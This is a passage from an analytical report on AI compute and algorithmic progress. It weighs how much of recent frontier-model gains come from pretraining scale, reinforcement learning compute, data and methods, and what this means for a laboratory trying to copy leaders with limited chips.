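The number that the MIT team set out to explain is in doubt. Ho's team assumed that software quality depends only on the year, so every laboratory in 2023 had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with an excellent method may use only a modest amount of data because it is already ahead. A statistical model that doesn't account for the better method will then underestimate how much data matters and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

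The estimates show some sign of this. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm constant, put the exponent for data at around 0.37, while Ho's team got about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so the team's estimate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the estimate could instead be too low if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. In his simulations, estimates of a true 45% annual rate of progress ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on how data and algorithms were related. Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

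If 22,000 is much too high, the MIT team may have no gap left to close. Getting within a factor of 6.5 of a doubtful number isn't strong evidence that the team's extrapolation is right.

Other estimates seem to agree on the speed of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of falling AI prices, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. However, most such estimates compare released models, whose developers used more compute every year, so they can't easily separate new ideas from old ideas that work better at scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model with less compute, but found too few starting points at different scales to test whether the gains depend on compute.

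Whether a developer's methods seem to improve can even depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else. The developer's methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers, over which the gain is fixed at 2.

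Better data is the main rival explanation for fast progress. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at his best guess of tenfold progress a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. He credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case that data made up most of the difference, since developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and artificially generated text. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, citing one large comparison in which a new dataset gave a tenfold gain, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

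Ho thinks that data and compute-dependent methods both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers. He thinks data better explains the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute. Under either explanation, a copier would need data or compute that publications don't provide.

### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

The transformer's history seems to contradict the idea that big advances need big compute. By Barnett's figures, one H100 at full speed could have run the original experiments in about 11 hours. When Josephson posted his account of the Sanderson project on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that researchers had also found mixture of experts and multi-query attention at about 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below today's largest training runs. The commenter added that the transformer was a large improvement even at small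 scale. The MIT team's gain of 7.9 for tiny models supports that.

The commenter argued that researchers need small experiments to predict what will happen at large scale, and that they can do so even when the gain at small scale is slight or negative. Multi-query attention is an easy case because it is meant to save memory when the model runs, and researchers can calculate the saving in advance. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

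In his essay for Epoch AI, Josephson had already answered a similar challenge from Tom Davidson. He wrote that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have. Such experiments are large enough to show which methods will bring gains at scale, so he expects well-funded laboratories to keep an advantage in finding those methods.

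A copier mostly avoids this problem, because another laboratory has already shown that the method works in a large model.

### What this means for a laboratory with fixed compute

If most past progress came from methods that improve with scale, a laboratory that can't get more chips should expect slower progress than the usual estimates suggest. Forethought calculated the difference from the earlier version of the MIT paper. With compute rising as it did between 2017 and 2025, training became 21,400 times more efficient, doubling about every seven months. For a developer held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the same period was 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months.

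Even 13 months is probably too optimistic for a lab today. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and a lab that already uses transformers can't make that switch again. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips.

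Training runs of 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP are very small for a company. A lab that stayed at DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would still get the large gains that transformers and Chinchilla scaling give at that scale, but it would miss the extra gains a rival gets by moving from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

Some advances help less as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that the benefit shrinks with more compute until it is better not to filter at all. A small laboratory would therefore gain more from a filtering method than a large one.

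Ho tentatively concludes in his Epoch AI essay that the need for training compute makes it less likely that software alone could produce a runaway acceleration in AI, though it doesn't rule one out. Researchers might still find methods that look poor at small scale but work very well at larger scales, or a large number of improvements that work equally well at any scale. He suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them already. He is less sure about gains from better data, which may not depend on compute in the same way.

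Forethought gives arguments in both directions about how fast AI would improve at fixed compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that such progress will stay slow. But new methods may become useful only at scales nobody has reached yet, so past progress at smaller scales may be a poor guide to how many there are. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP might still find many improvements that are useless at 10^27.

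Forethought also argues that compute-dependent methods get easier to discover as compute rises. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a poor implementation would now beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody with a large cluster would soon notice. By this reasoning, rivals with similar compute will probably find such a method even if its inventor keeps it secret.

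## GPT-4.5 and the gains from larger pretraining runs

The simplest way to improve a language model is to train a larger one on more text, which requires no new method. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time. Published papers describe how scaling works, but a rival using the same method still needs the same compute to get the same gain.

### Why each step costs more than the last

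By the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern transformers, ten times more compute removes about 19% of a model's avoidable error. The next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. The table applies this to four sizes of training run, with H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and working at 35% of their theoretical speed, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rent | Avoidable error left |
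|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7.9 million | $16 million | 100% |
| 10^26 | 79 million | $160 million | 81% |
| 10^27 | 790 million | $1.6 billion | 65% |
| 10^28 | 7.9 billion | $16 billion | 53% |

The first step costs about $144 million extra and removes 19 points of error, while the second costs an extra $1.4 billion and removes 16. The curve comes from very small models, and other researchers have found steeper ones. With DeepMind's exponent of 0.154, each step would remove 30% of the remaining error but still cost ten times as much as the step before.

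### What a rival needs to repeat a large run

In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about five and a half months, and finishing in three months would take about 370,000. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, so he thought that using half of them for one three-month run would be irresponsible.

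A run on 200,000 H100s would also need up to 140 megawatts for the chips alone, since each draws up to 700 watts. Transformer reported that only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought large enough for such a run on a single site. Other companies would have to link several sites, which is less efficient.

OpenAI had to link clusters to train GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* collects remarks from a discussion of the run by OpenAI's staff. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute and that the software used for GPT-4 needed changes to handle the job. The team made several very large trial runs first. Early in the real run, training was so slow that the projected finish was about two years away, and engineers had to fix a series of problems before the estimate became realistic. One fault they tracked down crashed the run only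 once every hundred or thousand steps.

A rival with the same number of chips would probably run into different faults, because its machines and network would differ. Experienced engineers would help it more than a published description would.

The supply of text also limits larger pretraining runs. Under Chinchilla scaling, a run with ten times the compute needs about three times as much text. OpenAI staff said that they were mostly limited by compute until GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, data was the tighter limit for some parts of the work.

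### Compute and recipes in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted the equation

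log-odds of the score = 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

plus a constant. The log-odds are ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), after a correction for lucky guesses. With a slope of 0.79, a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to the model.

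The formula 10^(effect ÷ 0.79) converts any effect into a multiple of compute. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute as in early 2023. All of that gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

Developers differed much more. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around 10 times, but the margins of error are so wide that these companies may have no advantage. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

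Mertens and colleagues then followed two kinds of model over time, the best-scoring model and the smallest one from a major developer that reached a score of 15%:

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| First and last model | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
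| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. The team attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, or 80% to 90% after rounding. Below the frontier, Nvidia's Minitron scored slightly better than Google's Flan-UL2 with one-fiftieth of the compute. The reduction in compute was about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

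Both results follow from the same growth rates. Shared progress made everyone's compute 7.5 times as effective, while the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. A company whose compute didn't grow could therefore reach a score that had once taken 7.5 times as much compute, or a higher one if it also improved its own methods, but it would still fall much further behind the leader. Matching the newest model takes more compute every year, even though imitating an old one takes less.

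However, the 50-fold saving applies to a low score, so it doesn't show that anyone could copy GPT-4.5 with a fiftieth of its compute. The compute figures also cover only a model's own training, so they understate the total compute behind a small model that learned from a larger teacher.

### How far to trust the 80% to 90%

GPT-4.5's training compute is the weakest number in the analysis. OpenAI never published it, and estimates differ enormously:

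| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Ten times GPT-4, the usual description | about 2 × 10^26 | 10 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 190 |

The highest figure is hard to believe. At 35% utilisation, a training run of that size would have occupied 500,000 H100s for nearly nine months and cost about $6.3 billion in rent, more than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. The figure probably comes from the website lifearchitect.ai, whose estimates the team used for closed models and describes as very uncertain.

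Assuming 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the same slope, compute would explain about 1.9 of the 2.5 points of improvement, or three quarters, so it would still be the largest factor, but by a smaller margin. Epoch AI's lower compute estimate would reduce the share to about 60%, though that comparison is circular because Epoch AI inferred the compute from the scores.

When the team repeated its analysis without the lifearchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model at the end of the period. Compute again made the largest contribution, 1.5 points. But the analysis puts V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times what V3 actually used. That figure matches a calculation that counts all of V3's weights instead of only those it uses for each token. With the right compute and the same slope, compute's contribution falls to about 0.5 points, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The error would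 also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. The rows of this second breakdown don't add up to its stated total either, so it gives the main result little support.

In another check, limited to the larger models of major developers, the slope was 0.47 instead of 0.79. This also suggests that extra compute may improve the largest models less than the main equation implies.

The study relies mainly on one test. The team found similar results on a set of hard mathematics problems, where shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute and the efficiency gap between individual models was 186-fold. The team left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute they use to answer. When it added them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

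### What GPT-4.5 gained

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports clear gains over GPT-4o, the company's previous general model. The table adds o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and DeepSeek's own results for R1:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
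| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 49.2% |

GPT-4.5 answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, R1 or o3-mini. OpenAI's testers also preferred its answers over GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question. But R1 matched GPT-4.5 in science and scored far higher in mathematics and programming, even though its base model took perhaps a fiftieth of the pretraining compute. Reasoning training did not give R1 or o3-mini comparable factual knowledge, which seems to depend much more on pretraining.

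GPT-4.5 also compared poorly on price, at $150 per million output tokens against $2.20 for R1. Lockwood calculated that it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output. It was slow too, and in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* Willison reports waiting 112 seconds for a drawing of a pelican. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found the improvement over GPT-4 subtle for ten times the pretraining compute.

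Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the general leap they wanted. A leaked version of the model's safety documentation called it "not a frontier model", a line that OpenAI removed as inaccurate, according to VentureBeat. In You's view, coding troubled OpenAI most, because the company believed its huge model was worse at it than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

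Despite the disappointment, scaling had delivered the expected gain. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a curve to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months and so presumably used similar methods. Extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, the curve predicted about the scores GPT-4.5 achieved, or slightly lower ones. But other methods could now improve models with much less compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, since o1 was better on most problems.

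OpenAI later stopped recommending GPT-4.5. Its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* directs most developers to GPT-4.1 or o3, which cost $2 per million input tokens instead of $75. A rival that had spent heavily on reproducing GPT-4.5 would have gained little commercially beyond better recall of facts and, in some users' view, better conversation.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The exact numbers are uncertain.

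Epoch AI uses round figures to illustrate how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller model. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Reinforcement learning (RL) is slower on a large model because the model has to write many answers during training, and larger models write more slowly. Total development didn't get cheaper. By Epoch AI's reading of projections reported by The Information, OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled to about $9 billion in 2025.

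Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Once post-training costs about as much as pretraining, tripling it roughly doubles the total cost, and a larger base model becomes attractive again.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta had plenty of chips but still got a poor result from its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed it as still in training and gave a preliminary compute estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, though Epoch AI put it above three times in another article. Epoch AI judged that Behemoth did not clearly beat the best rival models on benchmarks.

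Behemoth shows that money and chips don't guarantee a leading model, but it is weaker evidence about very large runs, because its estimated compute was only about 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. By the same table, xAI's Grok-3 used nearly nine times as much compute as Behemoth. We also can't tell from the scores alone whether data, architecture, post-training or engineering was at fault.

xAI's later model, Grok 4, is a better test of scale. Transformer reported that people did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although it had more pretraining than any other model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to that level without equally good algorithms. Compute still lets a company stay close to the frontier when its weaker methods alone would not.

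### Pretraining in 2026

Large pretraining runs returned in 2026, but their developers disclose very little. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited it to selected partners. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists large gains over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. The score rose from 53.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, and from 40.0% to 56.8% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

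Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Mythos's improvement came from pretraining. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a substantial part to come from larger or better pretraining. He guessed, based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, that the total was around 10^27 FLOP. The article also cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and notes that 10^27 FLOP is roughly what the long-term trend in training compute predicts for a leading model. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos used about five times as much compute as the usual estimate for GPT-4.5. You had expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027.

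OpenAI was preparing its own large model, known as Spud, at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "a new pre-train" in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, but gave no figure for compute. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, though a larger one could easily have gone unreported.

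Some Chinese companies are trying to follow. ByteDance is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* in August. If the model is a mixture of experts, its size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

The cost of matching older base models seems to be falling quickly. Magic, a company that builds coding models, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around $0.5 million. It compared models by how well they predict text that it had kept out of training. A run costing about $4 million beat every open base model it tested this way. These are Magic's own results, and the $0.5 million excludes the research that produced the training recipe.

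Magic's figures also show shrinking returns. Over four runs, each about ten times larger than the last, its error on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194. Magic says it doesn't yet have 100,000 chips and intends to keep scaling. A company that already has them could use the same recipe for a larger run than Magic can currently do.

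## Reinforcement learning at larger scale, from o1 to o3 and Grok 4

DeepSeek spent $294,000 on the reinforcement learning (RL) that produced R1. In January 2025, just after R1's release, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The method was public, but keeping up with the leaders soon took far more chips than DeepSeek had used.

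### How far RL compute has grown

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero about 100,000 chip-hours of RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of pretraining compute, measured in chip time. Measured in FLOP, the share was probably under 0.2%, because R1-Zero's chips sat idle so much. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed in RL, against 15% to 35% in pretraining, so the two measures can differ widely.

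When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1, it showed a graph on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute they meant. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the AIME problems. A model with so little total training compute would have solved hardly any.

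Other developers got good scores with very little RL:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | FLOP |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | FLOP |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 3.75% | chip-hours |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 100%, by xAI's account | unclear |

Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1. But Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on examples generated by R1, and Microsoft had used examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Through distillation, both companies got much of the benefit of another lab's RL.

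The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's launch video of July 2025. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and takes it to mean that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the tenfold increase from o1 to o3.

Outside estimates are hard to reconcile with xAI's chart. Epoch AI estimates that training took roughly 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. If Grok 4 used Grok 3's base model, its RL took less than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Both estimates are rough, and Grok 4's base model may have taken less compute than Grok 3's, so this doesn't show that the chart is wrong.

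If instead half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to RL, that half would have taken 72 days on the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus data centre, treated as H100s running at 20% of theoretical speed, or over nine months at 5%. Even the shorter run would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the true cost was a tenth of that, xAI still spent more than 200 times what DeepSeek paid for R1. The chart is good evidence that RL had become a major cost, but weak evidence that the ratio of RL to pretraining compute was exactly one to one.

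### Does RL take more than half of all compute?

An October 2026 article in Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article gives no source for this figure, and no laboratory is known to have published such a breakdown.

The closest public statement is from Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. He told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of Scale's training work involves RL. His remark is about one supplier's work, not about chips, so it supports the trend but not the number.

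It is also unclear what total the half refers to. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024, half of spending on final training runs would have been about $250 million, and half of spending on all research compute about $2.5 billion. If the total also covers the chips that serve customers, half of it is larger still. "RL-related techniques" probably includes older methods, such as training on human preferences, since the one-twentieth share in early 2024 predates o1.

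Companies also differ greatly in how much compute they use for post-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On their account, 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. They think that by Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch, Google had used less than 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that it still used relatively little for Gemini 3. They put Alibaba's Qwen team at around 5% in January 2026. These are also industry estimates, but they make it unlikely that every large American developer had passed half by then.

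### Methods that win small and lose large

A lab choosing an RL method would want to try several cheaply and then scale up the best. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested whether this works. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mainly training a model with 8 billion weights on math problems. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost over $800,000, nearly three times the published cost of R1's RL, though GB200s probably rent for more.

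They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as RL compute grows:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R_0 is the score before RL and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling, the score the method would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

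Two hypothetical methods illustrate the danger. Both start at 25% and have B = 1.5. The faster method has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 chip-hours, while the slower one has a ceiling of 61% and reaches its halfway point at 3,000.

| RL compute (chip-hours) | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| 4,000 | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| 16,000 | 49.6% | 58.3% |

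A team that stopped at 1,000 chip-hours would choose the quick method and give up nearly nine points at 16,000.

Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real design choices. Small batches, in which the model learns from fewer problems at each step, looked better early on but ended lower than large ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. In their starting recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some designs became unstable only after about 4,000 chip-hours, so a shorter test would miss the problem.

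But the same study found that, for stable methods, the curve fitted to the first half of a run could predict the second half. When fitted to one run's first 50,000 chip-hours, it correctly forecast the result at 100,000. A laboratory could therefore compare the predicted ceilings of several methods instead of their early scores.

This reduces the compute needed for a test, but each test still needs a lot of it. The team usually ignored the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run, because including them made the fits unreliable. A group with 16 chips would need four days to get past that point and three weeks to reach the 8,000 chip-hours that the team used for many of its predictions. At that rate it could test about 17 designs in a year. It would also need to repeat runs, since three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

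A copier can skip much of this by adopting the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques and did better in the team's tests than recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. The team also published code for fitting the curves. But its longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and an RL stage like the one xAI's chart implies would take hundreds of millions. Nobody has shown publicly that the curves stay predictable at that scale, or for long tasks with tools instead of mathematics problems.

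### What a weaker base model costs

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which beat the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail how much the base model matters. Pretraining a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, so they used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

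The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on games between human players, then fine-tuned them on artificial reasoning traces that list possible continuations before choosing a move. The last stage was RL on chess puzzles with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1. A model scored 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on four model sizes, each with several amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations.

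The results fit a simple formula:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

The function f gives a higher score to a base model with a lower loss, meaning it predicts held-out games better. The slope g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, rises with the amount of text the model saw in pretraining and, more weakly, with the model's size. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, so the base model mattered no less as RL compute grew.

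A weaker base model therefore scores lower after the same RL and also gains less from each further increase in RL compute. Suppose that, after the same RL, a strong base scores 45% and gains 8 points for each further tenfold increase, while a weak one scores 30% and gains 5 (again, invented numbers). The weak one needs 1,000 times the RL compute to reach 45%. If both developers spend ten times more, the gap widens from 15 points to 18. A copier with the full RL recipe but a poor base model would fall further behind as both sides scaled up.

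For the model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little compute, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL works poorly on a weak model. Using the fitted formula, the team estimated a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. These are shares of FLOP, and RL's share of chip-hours would be higher because it uses chips less efficiently.

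RL mainly raised the chance that a single attempt at a puzzle would succeed. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining often raised that chance more. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

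The team then checked the pattern on mathematics text by pretraining a language model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens and running the later stages from 14 checkpoints. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the mathematics test used one small model and the largest chess runs used about 10^20 FLOP of RL, roughly a sixtieth of what R1-Zero probably used. Still, the result agrees with DeepSeek's failures on small models, and it suggests that having a good open-weight base model helps a copier more than extra RL compute.

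### Ord's argument that the gains come from longer reasoning

In November 2025, Ord argued that RL improves reasoning models more by letting them make good use of much longer answers than by making them better at any given length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its non-reasoning predecessor at the same length, and most of its advantage came from reasoning traces about 30 times as long. Epoch AI, whose data he used, had judged the two effects about equal.

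His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Each plots the AIME score against compute over a hundredfold range:

| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Compute for each answer | about 20% to 80% |
| RL training compute | about 33% to 66% |

Scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with compute per answer, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% requires 100 times the compute per answer or 10,000 times the RL compute. The 10,000 is rounded, and at 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, the figure is closer to 4,000. On OpenAI's later graph for o3, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from 26% to 88%, which implies about 7,000 for the 20% to 80% gain.

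He found similar ratios between models. A tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison isn't independent support.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small share of it. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, using ten times as much for o3 raised the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, that would need five years of the world's electricity production. The million-fold estimate relies on older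 studies of how inference compute trades against training compute, one of them on board games, so it is much less certain than the comparison on the AIME. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before scaling it stopped being cheap.

If he is right, much of the cost of reasoning moves from training to use. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million output tokens, 10 million answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would cost $22,000. Reasoning traces 30 times as long would raise that to $660,000 a day, more than twice what DeepSeek spent on all of R1's RL. A developer could then reproduce the training cheaply but still lack the chips to offer the model to many users, especially where chips are scarce.

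### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL brings most of its gains through longer answers, but argues that the added cost is short-lived. It estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the total cost. That is about a fivefold drop in cost per year, at the low end of the estimated range.

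Cheaper chips, distillation and shorter reasoning all contribute to the fall in price. A company willing to stay a year behind could therefore serve last year's abilities for a fifth to a tenth of the original price, but it would still pay full price to match the newest model. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read the slopes off a few points on a company's graphs, and better methods can change the slopes. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Doubling the RL slope on OpenAI's graph would cut 10,000 to 100, the same factor as for running time. But those tests used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they show that the slope depends on the method, but not what it is at the frontier.

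The slope may be poor partly because answers grow longer during training. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. Developers can limit this by cutting off long reasoning, as Khatri and colleagues did.

Running an old model for longer does not fully substitute for RL. Epoch AI points out that RL makes possible some tasks that earlier models could not do however long they ran, including many of the long software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. RL and long answers work together, and anyone copying these models needs enough compute for both.

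### The 2025 forecast and what followed

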